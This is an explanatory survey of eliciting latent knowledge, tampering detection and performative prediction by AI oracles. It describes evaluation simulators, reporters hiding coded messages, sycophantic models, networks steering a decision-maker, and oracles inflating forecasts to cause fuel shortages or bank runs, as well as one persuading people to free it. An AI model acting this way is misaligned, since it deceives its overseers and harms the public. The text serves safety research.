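The training data contain only nights like the first two, so the translator and the simulator both get perfect scores. If people sometimes label a night wrongly, the simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

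Friedl and colleagues, at LSE and elsewhere, made this argument precise in 2026. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator could be a person, a program or another AI.

### Whose sensors, and what counts as honest

Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable to an agent making a decision if the agent has immediate access to its value at that moment, and latent otherwise. The same fact can therefore be observable to one party and latent to another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable to Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. A variable can also be latent to an agent that has the data from which to infer it. If a drone sends its operator the raw points from its laser scanner, the shapes of the objects around it remain latent for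 both, though the drone may be far better at inferring them.

In ELK, a fact is latent if it is hidden from the people asking, even if the oracle can infer it. For example, the weather station does not record sunshine, but the oracle may be able to infer it from the temperature.

Friedl and colleagues define a truthful answer in the usual way, but their definition of an honest answer is narrower than the one that suits an oracle that reports probabilities. They call an answer honest if it names the value to which the agent's own model assigns the highest probability. An agent that gives sunshine 60%, rain 20% and fog 20% is honest if it answers "sunshine", and it would give the same answer if it gave sunshine 99%. They chose this definition partly because chatbots seldom state probabilities when they assert things. Honest probabilities contain more information because they show both the most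 likely value and how likely it is.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) distinguishes its problem from the one that proper scoring rules solve, because ELK requires training that leaves the model honest on questions for which it will never receive a reward.

### When rewarding the truth rewards honesty

Engineers can't see a model's beliefs, so they can't directly reward honest answers, but they can reward true answers when they know the truth. Friedl and colleagues show that for some agents the honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

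Their theorem requires the agent to be in a position to guess correctly, meaning that its observations always make one value the most likely and that this value is the correct one with probability 1. They prove that this condition holds only if the observations settle the question with probability 1. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time doesn't meet it, and neither does an oracle forecasting tomorrow's rain. The condition is more plausible for the vault, where a good enough model may leave no doubt about what happened to the diamond.

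The agent must also be close to robustly capable. A robustly capable agent chooses the best policy however conditions in its environment change, for example after a wind gauge jams. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent close to this ideal must have nearly correct probabilities about its environment. If the observations settle the question, the true value has a real probability of 1. Once the agent's error is below one half, it therefore gives that value a probability above one half, which makes the truth its best guess. The result assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its own reward, so it does not cover forecasts that change the event they predict.

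A less capable agent also does best by stating its best guess if an infallible checker rewards it for being right. But training on true labels can work differently from an incentive. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned to admit their false answers, in the hope that they would also admit to hidden objectives. When the training questions were hard ones that the model consistently got wrong, training on admissions that matched the truth largely removed this wider honesty, while training on admissions that matched the model's beliefs restored much of it. This is probably because making a model say its answer was wrong when it thinks the answer was right trains it to say things it doesn't believe. So true labels are good training for honesty only on questions where the model knows the truth, and engineers may find it hard to tell which questions those are.

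### What mistaken feedback teaches

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the next two theorems with a model that judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the model earns a reward when its answer matches the engineer's best guess.

Suppose the engineer never notices bugs that appear only when a list is empty. This mistake is learnable, because the model can tell from the code that the engineer will mark the code correct. For such code, the model's best guess about the code is "incorrect" and its best guess about the label is "correct", and only the second earns the reward. The first theorem is that every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator when there are learnable mistakes like this. More training won't help, because it brings the model closer to the engineer's judgement.

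Random mistakes are less harmful, as with the resolver that settled the news questions. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the honest answer still matches the other 90% of labels and is still the best answer to give.

Suppose the engineers train only on code short enough that the labels are always right. Outside training, the model will be given code in which an attacker has hidden a failure too subtle for any engineer to find. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" are both perfect policies on the training examples, but they give different answers about the attacker's code. The second theorem generalises this. If the evaluator is always right in training but is sometimes wrong outside it, and the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

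### What the impossibility result leaves open

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the training strategy is "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. Given that assumption, it remains to show that the evaluation simulator is among the agents that perform perfectly in training. The theorem does not give the probability that the strategy outputs the simulator, and it would hold even if the chance were one in a million.

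The result is stronger in the paper's abstract, where no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone "with certainty produces an honest agent". That claim needs the assumption of indifference. If developers knew that ordinary training strongly favoured translators over simulators, they could rely on feedback about behaviour alone, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

There are several possible solutions. Developers might add a preference among equally capable agents, such as a penalty that penalises simulators more than translators. They might use access to the model's internals to check whether they have a simulator or a translator. Or networks might tend to generalise honestly anyway. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, so its designers need one of these solutions too.

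Findings cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) offer some evidence for a helpful tendency. Networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can correct some of the weaker model's errors. But according to *Trust Functions* (2026), models trained this way still perform worse than models trained on true labels, and confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the test questions differ from the training ones.

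Favouring simplicity favours honesty only if the honest reporter is simpler than the human simulator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so translating that might take very little extra calculation. But if the predictor's model of the world is organised very differently from ours, the translation could be longer than a decent model of how people judge pictures. A language model may be biased towards the simulator from the start, because pretraining has already trained it to predict what people would write.

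### Three proposals and their counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which created the vault example, ran a contest for ways to train an honest reporter. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, which won a total of $274,000, and group most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. A counterexample here is any conceivable world, however unlikely, in which the method would fail. It shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, but is weak evidence that it would fail in practice.

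One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. Suppose the camera shows the same picture on two nights, but the diamond is safe on one and gone on the other. A simulator answers "safe" both times, while a translator's answers differ, so training could reward answers that vary when the picture does not. However, a simulator can produce this variety by chance. If a person who saw the picture would think theft 2% likely, the simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "gone" on a random 2% of nights. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but reveal nothing about the diamond.

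To rule out random variety, other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might have to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. The reporter could then send coded messages. "The diamond is there" and "the diamond is still there" mean the same to a person, but the choice between them can carry a signal. Engineers could make codes much harder to build by restricting the answers to yes or no and requiring them to be consistent with each other. But nothing observable would settle some questions, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and the reporter could use its answers to those as a code. Whether anyone has tampered with the camera may be one of these questions. The Alignment Research Center considered this a more pessimistic assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to the proposals that failed only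 under it.

Another proposal trains the model to imitate a series of increasingly careful evaluators, each labelled with its place in the series, and then asks it to imitate an evaluator far more careful than any in the data. The hope is that this evaluator would report the truth, but good tampering might still fool it. The labels add another risk, because a model that has learned how the data was produced may behave badly when given a label that the data could never have contained.

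### Asking for a stricter evaluator

Harris and colleagues have since tried something close to this last idea. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and trained it to say whether the answer was right. Each prompt also gave a number s, between 0.5 and 1.5, describing how suggestible the evaluator was. Before some technical adjustments, the rewards were as follows.

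| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

With very suggestible evaluators, agreeing with a wrong sum therefore earned more reward than correcting it. After training, the model received a description of an evaluator with no suggestibility, a kind it had never seen. Its rate of wrong agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions, and its accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. Shuffling the descriptions in training removed the benefit, so the model was using their meaning and not just the extra text.

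The averages combine six training runs that learned to follow the description with three that remained as sycophantic as the original model. The task was also easier than eliciting latent knowledge. Whenever s was below 1, correcting a wrong sum earned more than agreeing with it, so training had directly rewarded the behaviour the researchers later wanted. In the vault example, by contrast, no evaluator in the training data would have rewarded the reporter for revealing a swap that people couldn't detect.

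In their other experiment, which had no such help, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automatic judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

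### Experiments with tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a test for language models. Each example is a short Python program in which a list, the vault, starts out holding a diamond. A protector and a robber then change things, and the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the contents are printed. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because the protector has left a rock that is just as hard and has rewritten the shine and printing measurements.

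The training data consist of 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough that nobody can fool the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Ten percent of the untrusted programs have three false positive readings, but the labels don't show which ones. The model learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector that ranks programs with a real diamond above those with three false readings.

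One of their better methods starts from failed tampering. If the hardness reading indicates a diamond and the printed contents don't, something odd has happened, even if nobody has labelled the program as tampered. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to tell such inconsistent programs from trusted ones, then applied it to programs whose readings all agreed. The method assumes that successful and failed tampering produce similar internal activity in the model.

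Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, though none matched a detector trained on the true answers. Results on three other datasets were more mixed. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that had a profit target and sometimes forged its bank's website to fool an auditor. A detector trained only on the trusted stories ranked the frauds above the honest successes, so the natural generalisation from easy examples was wrong in this case. In the most realistic dataset, where the model had to tell correct functions from wrong ones that happened to pass their tests, no method performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers.

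Later work has tried more methods without finding a reliable one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors that flag cases in which a model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted examples. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The approach may be good enough for sending suspicious cases to a human reviewer when little is at stake, but it is a poor basis for trusting a guardrail.

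Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, start from the same ambiguity as Friedl and colleagues. If a shortcut works on every training example, the data cannot determine whether the model should learn the shortcut or the intended concept. Daniels and colleagues propose learning a set of concepts that all fit the training data but disagree on new inputs. For the vault, one concept might track the diamond and another the picture, and investigators would examine the nights when the two disagree. Someone still has to decide which concept is right, which is difficult if the investigation fails to detect the tampering.

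### From easy questions to hard ones

All these schemes depend to some extent on easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trained on questions that people can check also gives good answers to questions they can't. The evidence on ordinary tasks is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on 802 simpler tasks, such as short plans, also improved on more complex ones under every training method except plain fine-tuning.

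Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked the questions in six standard tests by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had performed on them. They then divided each test into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened. Across large gaps, it sometimes made the model perform worse than before.

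Both studies measure whether a model can solve harder problems. The vault question is different because it is hard for people, but the model may already have the answer. Kordi and colleagues also found that human ratings of difficulty, such as school grade, had little to do with how difficult problems were for language models. This gives some reason for hope, since questions that nobody can check need not be unusual for the model.

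*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It compares methods that learn from easy labelled examples with methods that use no labels and look for answers that are consistent according to the model. The easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger. The harder task was to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options.

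They then added a distraction to the prompt, a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This suggests that the methods pick up whatever stands out most to the model, and that a character's opinion stands out a good deal. A method meant to find the translator may therefore find the simulator instead.

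A test with political statements gave a similar result. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Methods without labels also have trouble when the intended concept hardly stands out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test that defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and its method did no better than guessing.

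One result was promising. A detector trained only on the number comparisons ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time with the larger of two models and 67% of the time with the smaller. Combining easy labels with label-free methods helped in some tests but not reliably.

For an oracle that reports probabilities, the results on unanswerable questions may matter most. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no factual answer and should get a middling score. Every method that did not use the true labels was about as confident on the values as on the mathematics. The researchers could see this only because they knew which statements were about values. On a real latent fact, the same overconfidence could go unnoticed until it caused an accident. The researchers did not test methods that retrain the whole model,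 so one of those might do better.

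## Finding out whether the answer changes the outcome

Telling people whether a diamond is still in a vault does not move the diamond, but some predictions can change the outcome they describe. For example, announcing on Monday that petrol may run out by Friday can send so many drivers to the pumps that it does run out. When a prediction is performative in this way, a proper score no longer guarantees that the oracle will report honestly.

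The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" performs an apology instead of describing one. Perdomo and colleagues brought it into machine learning in 2020, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026). In one of the survey's examples, a navigation system sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet road, and the road jams. In another, a bank predicts that a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey also describes how some American school districts forecast which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them graduate, which would make the forecast wrong.

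### A fuel shortage that the forecast helps to cause

Suppose an oracle announces the probability *p* that a town's petrol stations will run dry this week. If it announces 0%, the chance of a shortage is 30%. Every extra 10 percentage points it announces sends enough worried drivers to the pumps to raise that chance by 5 points, so the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

The oracle's belief now depends on what it reports, so an honest report has to match the belief the oracle holds after making it. If it announces 40%, the chance becomes 50%, and if it announces 80%, the chance becomes 70%. Solving *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p* gives 60%, the only accurate announcement. Such a report is a fixed point, which means it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted.

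The expected Brier penalty is

(0.3 + 0.5*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.7 − 0.5*p*)*p*² = 0.3 − 0.1*p*.

The squared and cubed terms cancel, so the penalty falls in a straight line as the report rises. The best report is therefore 100%.

| Report | True probability after the report | Penalty from misreporting | Penalty from unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
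| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two middle columns show why. The expected penalty is still (*r* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*), where *r* is the report and *b* the belief. With the rain gauge, the oracle couldn't change the second term. Here it can shrink that term by making the shortage more certain. Raising the report from 60% to 100% adds 0.04 to the penalty for inaccuracy but subtracts 0.08 for unpredictability. The oracle therefore gets a better score by giving the town a false forecast that increases its risk of running out of fuel.

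The logarithmic score does not solve the problem. The oracle avoids reporting 100% because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, but its best report is still about 82%, and when it reports that, the true probability is only 71%.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already studied this kind of response, in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast. The fuel shortage is a case of Chan's formula with the drift set to one half. Chan proved that no strictly proper score makes the undistorted probability the best report, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. With drift, the forecaster gains by exaggerating its confidence. Chan also modelled the opposite response, in which a confident forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. There the forecaster gains by understating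 its confidence.

### A bank run with two honest forecasts

Some questions have more than one fixed point. Suppose an oracle announces the risk of a run on a bank. If it announces a risk below 50%, depositors stay calm and the actual risk is 20%. If it announces 50% or more, they queue to withdraw their money and the actual risk is 95%. Reports of 20% and 95% are then both honest, because each is correct once depositors have heard it.

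The expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. An oracle that minimises this penalty will therefore announce 95% and cause the run. Checking its record would reveal nothing wrong, since banks would fail about as often as it predicted.

A question can also have no honest answer. Suppose engineers open the sluices whenever the oracle puts the chance of a flood at 30% or more. The chance is 5% with the sluices open and 60% with them shut, so any report below 30% is too low and any report of 30% or more is too high. The best-scoring report is 30%, the lowest at which the engineers open the sluices. The question has no honest answer only because the engineers' response jumps at a threshold. If the true probability changes with the report without jumps, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point.

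### How far the best report strays from the truth

The most thorough analysis is by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For two outcomes, the main condition follows from the convex curve G that lies behind every proper score. Write *f*(*r*) for the true probability after a report of *r*. The expected reward is then G(*r*) + (*f*(*r*) − *r*)G′(*r*). At the best report its rate of change is zero, unless that report is exactly 0 or 1, so

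(*r* − *f*(*r*)) · G″(*r*) = *f*′(*r*) · G′(*r*).

The left side is the error in the report multiplied by how sharply the curve bends. The right side is the report's influence on the event multiplied by the curve's slope. If the report is honest, the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too. Then either a small change in the report has no effect on the event, or the report is at the bottom of the curve, which is 50% for the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if people's response is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the probability of either coincidence is zero. The best report is therefore almost never honest, unless it expresses complete certainty.

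The more the report can influence the outcome, the more dishonest the best report can be. Let L be the most that the true probability can move for each point of change in the report. Under the Brier score, the best report is off by at most L/2. For example, if a 10-point change in the report moves the true probability by at most 1 point, the best report is off by at most 5 points. If L is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and the best report is within L/(2(1 − L)) of it.

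In the fuel example L is 0.5, so the error can't exceed 25 points, and it was 20. If the drivers reacted less to the report, making the true probability 0.48 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point would still be 60%. The best report would be about 63%, with a true probability of about 61%, an error that may be too small to matter in practice.

With two outcomes, a better-designed score can nearly remove the error. If G is the exponential curve e^(K*r*), the ratio of slope to bend is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. In the fuel example, setting K to 50 gives a best report of 62% and a true probability of 61%.

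However, this score penalizes misreports very unevenly. With K at 50, the penalty for a misreport of a given size is over 4,000 times as large when the belief is two thirds as when it is one half. A network trained on this score would learn a lot from some questions and almost nothing from others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every score that keeps the error small for all responses of a given strength has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential score also still rewards some fixed points more than others. As written, it gives the highest reward to the highest fixed point, which in the bank example is the one that causes the run.

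This near-solution does not extend to three or more outcomes, such as no shortage, a short one and a long one. A report on two outcomes can vary only along a line, and the exponential curve bends sharply all along it. Adding a third outcome lets the report vary in other directions too, and no curve bends sharply enough in all of them. Some error therefore remains whichever proper score the designer chooses, and when the report's influence on the outcome is weak, the error is at least proportional to that influence.

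To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated how people respond to forecasts. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit whenever L was 0.5 or less. They then ran 1,000 simulations with random responses to forecasts of five outcomes, and 948 finished. The average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.10. An oracle would be that far off if it put one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. Half of the errors were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. The simulated forecasts often had a strong effect on the outcome, so these figures are poor estimates of the error on real questions.

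The term "performatively optimal" can mislead readers. Kehrenberg and colleagues use it for the prediction with the lowest penalty, which they describe as usually the more desirable target. That makes sense for a company that only wants its model to make few errors, but for an oracle, the "optimal" report is the 100% forecast that empties the pumps.

### Why ordinary training might never reward this

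These theorems describe a system that chooses its report to maximize its expected score, taking into account how the report affects the outcome. It isn't obvious why an oracle would do that.

An oracle trained on past events, like the forecasters that learned from old news, cannot have caused a shortage that happened before it made its report. If shortages happened in 60% of the cases, reporting 100% gives it a higher loss than reporting 60%. Even with fresh data, the usual training algorithm treats the recorded outcome as fixed, so its calculation ignores any effect the report had on the drivers.

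Suppose that without any forecast the town runs dry in 30% of weeks. An oracle trained on those weeks announces 30%, drivers react, and the town now runs dry in 45% of weeks. Engineers retrain the oracle on the new data, and it announces 45%, which raises the rate to 52.5%. Each round halves the distance to 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. For the bank, it would settle on 20% or 95% depending on where it started, not on which report scored better. The reports are wrong until the retraining settles, but the process never rewards the oracle for influencing the outcome.

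*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) supports this view with an experiment. A simple model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next round. A model could therefore accept a worse score now to get better scores later. Models trained by plain gradient descent almost never did this.

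### How a model could learn it anyway

Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of training, population-based training, which runs many models side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models now often fell into the trap, though the score was unchanged. Those that happened to make the odd prediction did better and were copied more often.

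Forecasting companies could produce the same effect without any special algorithm. Suppose a firm runs one fuel forecaster that honestly reports 60% and another that always reports 100%, each in its own group of towns. Over several hundred forecasts, the second will probably have the better Brier score, and the firm will keep it. Customers who choose between firms by track record would likewise favor those whose forecasters report 100%.

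In a second test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent could gain half a point now or give it up to gain a whole point on the next round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, still gave up the half point 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without selection among models. The agent tended to repeat itself, so one sacrifice usually followed another, and the algorithm credited the later sacrifice with the reward from the earlier one.

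Reinforcement learning on live questions could reward influence more directly. If a model announces a different report in each town and each town's outcome then determines the reward, reports of 100% will get a higher reward on average than reports of 60%, and the algorithm will strengthen them even if it has no information about drivers. This doesn't happen when several attempts at a question share a single outcome that none of them affected, as in training on past news.

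It is harder to rule out that a model will work out its influence for itself. A model that reasons before answering could compare the likely results of announcing 60% and 100% and choose the one with the better score. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that training on historical data can't prevent this. "Report what you believe" and "give the report with the best expected score" lead to identical answers on every past event, so both fit the training data perfectly. The two rules give different answers only once people start responding to the model's reports.

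Rubi and Johannes also give a reason to expect the honest policy. Both policies have to calculate the probabilities, but the second also needs a further calculation that was never rewarded in training. The honest policy is therefore simpler and should be easier to learn. A commenter on their post thought it obvious that an oracle would by default care only about its current prediction. One of the authors replied that this was more likely than not, but that there was "no gradient pushing towards it". Such an oracle could still cause the bank run, because the run improves the score of that prediction.

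The simplicity argument seems right for a small network trained only on forecasts. It is weaker for a language model already trained on other tasks, because such a model may already have the extra machinery. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, reinforcement learning on other tasks had strengthened the model's attention to the grader.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists search inside the model, selection and generalisation from historical data as routes to this behaviour, and adds that future developers may not use gradient-based training at all. Hudson also trained small networks with a signal that does include influence. The networks predicted the results of eight possible actions, a simulated decision-maker used those predictions to choose an action, and the gradient ran through that choice. The networks became more accurate about the chosen action by steering the decision-maker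 towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The setting was artificial, but the networks learned to manipulate the decision-maker without needing to reason about people.

No experiment has yet shown that a language model trained on past events skews its forecasts to change what happens. The worry is that nothing in that training would prevent it, and that doing so would improve the scores builders use to judge a forecaster. The remedies, such as scoring only reports that nobody saw, all have drawbacks, so it helps to know which questions need them.

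### Testing whether a forecast makes a difference

For some questions, common sense is enough to tell whether the oracle's answer will change the outcome. People's reactions to a rain forecast don't affect whether it rains, and a report that stays sealed until the event is over can't affect the event. But many questions are less clear, such as whether a company will miss its sales target after investors have read the oracle's forecast.

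Checking whether shortages follow high reports more often than low ones doesn't show whether the reports change the outcome. A good oracle gives high reports to towns that are going to run dry anyway, so shortages would follow high reports more often even if nobody had heard the reports.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, borrow the solution from drug trials. In July 2026 they described a test in which chance, not the forecaster, decides what to predict. Their version assigns a prediction of yes or no. Adapted to the fuel oracle, it would go like this:

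1. The builders choose a number of similar towns.
2. For each town they toss a coin and announce either 20% or 80%, whatever the oracle believes.
3. They record which towns run dry.
4. They compare the rates in the two groups with a standard statistical test, such as the chi-squared test. If the rates differ by more than chance would readily explain, the announcement made a difference.

Because of the coin toss, the two groups of towns should be alike in everything except what they heard.

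Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive how many cases the test needs. If *s* is the sum of the two groups' true rates and *d* is the difference between them, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²).

The chi-squared statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the fuel example, announcements of 20% and 80% lead to shortage rates of 40% and 70%, so *s* is 1.1, *d* is 0.3, and each group needs about 22 towns. If the rates were 50% and 52%, each group would need about 4,800. The formula gives the group size at which an average result just reaches significance, so the test would still miss a real effect about half the time. A careful builder would plan for roughly twice as many cases.

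For any given budget, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these cases "regions of indistinguishability". A negative result therefore means only that any effect is probably too small for the test to detect.

They found no data collected to study the question, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website, ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a detectable difference in the men's section but not in the women's. Because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare, the test detected the men's effect in only 9.4% of samples of 10,000, rising to 52.3% of samples of 100,000. No one was forecasting anything, so this is evidence about the test's statistics, not about whether people respond to forecasts.

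The test also assumes that outcomes arrive promptly, that the records are accurate, and that the effect is about the same everywhere. If a high forecast caused panic in some towns and sensible rationing in others, the two effects could cancel out, and the test would show no effect.

Step 2 is a problem for an oracle that the public trusts. Announcing a random 80% chance of a shortage would deceive a town and might empty its pumps, and doing the same with bank runs would be indefensible. Builders could instead toss a coin to decide whether to publish the oracle's real report. If the risk of a shortage is 30% without an announcement and 60% after an honest announcement of 60%, this test also needs about 22 towns in each group. It measures the effect of publishing a report at all, which is usually what the builders want to know.

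Neither version works for a single event, such as a national election, because there is nothing to randomise. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on betting markets in politics, points out that donors, journalists and campaign staff respond to market prices, but also to polls, debates and each other. Isolating the effect of the price would take something like an accident that moved the price while nothing else changed. The paper leaves the size of the effect open. Even its direction can vary, since a candidate who looks certain to win may attract money, or supporters may stay at home.

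### Whether people move when an AI forecasts

For an AI's forecast to change an event, people have to hear it, change their minds and then act differently. Researchers have mostly studied whether people change their minds.

In laboratory settings, people do change their estimates when they see an AI's answer. *AI-augmented predictions* gave 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an AI assistant. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One of the two was designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often such events usually happen, but its users were still more accurate than the control group. One unusual question strongly affected the results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answering factual questions shifted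 their stated probabilities towards a language model's answer. They shifted less when it was wrong, which suggests that they were not just copying.

Outside the laboratory, the effect is harder to see. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether the crowd's forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions, all open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, had moved towards language models' forecasts. They had, but they had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts do when news comes in. After allowing for that, the crowd had closed about 2.3% of its distance from the models' forecasts, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

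This is weak evidence that AI forecasts have no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its second reading came from early February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and the AI forecasts it used to measure influence came from later models. The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so its members had little reason to defer to them. Anxious drivers or depositors might behave differently.

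Spiro's other result matters more for the fuel shortage. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. For human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If drivers asked a hundred different neighbours about the petrol, many of the mistakes would cancel out, but with three different chatbots most drivers would get much the same number and go to buy petrol at the same time.

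## Removing the incentive to steer the outcome

In the fuel example, a proper score rewards the oracle for announcing 100%. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this reward. These methods lead to different reports, partly because "how likely is a shortage?" has more than one honest answer. The chance is 30% if nobody announces anything, and 60% if the oracle announces 60%, the one number that is still right after drivers have heard it.

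### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

An oracle can't profit from its influence if its builders reward it only when it has none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. For the fuel question it works like this:

1. The oracle reports a probability, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the report. The chance of erasure is small, say 1%.
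3. After an erasure, no person ever reads the report. An automated system keeps a hidden copy, waits to see whether the town runs dry, and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the report.

The reward is I × S, where S is the proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The report therefore affects the reward only in weeks when drivers never hear it. In those weeks the chance of a shortage is 30% whatever the report was, so the best report is 30%. Because the oracle has to answer before the draw, people also read 30% in the other 99% of weeks.

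Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a much worse case than a fuel shortage, in which a superintelligent oracle could give an answer that would persuade people to set it free. The oracle gains nothing by giving that answer, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever anyone reads it. The argument requires that the oracle cares only about the current episode's reward, can't tamper with the automated scorer, and can't predict the draw that decides whether people read its report. If it knew that people would read a particular report, it would receive zero reward whatever number it gave, so it would have no reason to be honest.

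The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure selects the current question as a training example. Unlike in ordinary training, the selection comes after the model has answered, so the model can't limit its good behaviour to the training questions.

The drawback is that the report describes a week in which nobody reads it, and that week isn't going to happen. If the town hears 30%, the chance of a shortage rises to 45%, so anyone who took the report as an ordinary forecast would underestimate the chance by 15 percentage points. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because someone reading the answer knows that the premise, "assuming nobody reads this", is false.

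Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, which nobody read, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts never reached zero, because each profitable company earned 30% more than the network had forecast.

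The scorer must also be able to check the answer when nobody has acted on it. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must still give the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no incentive to answer well. Training this way also takes many questions, about 100,000 to collect 1,000 examples at an erasure rate of 1%, and some of the erased reports will be warnings that people needed.

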